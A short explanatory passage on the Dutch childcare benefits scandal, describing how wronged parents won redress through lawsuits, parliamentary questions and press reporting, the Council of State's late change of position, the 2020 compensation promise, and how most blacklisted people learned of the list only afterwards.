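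For years, parents who went to court lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the rule that parents must repay everything, and changed its position only in October 2019. It later admitted that it had kept to the rule for too long.

The parents succeeded by combining lawsuits with political and press pressure. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven parents, kept pressing the authority for documents. Members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten repeatedly questioned ministers, and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL published what they found. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged parent at least 30,000 euros.

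These parents knew something had happened because their payments stopped and they received demands for money. The families in Eindhoven could also compare their experiences, since they had used the same agency. Most people on the blacklist had no such clue and learned they were on it only when the authority wrote to them after shutting the list down.
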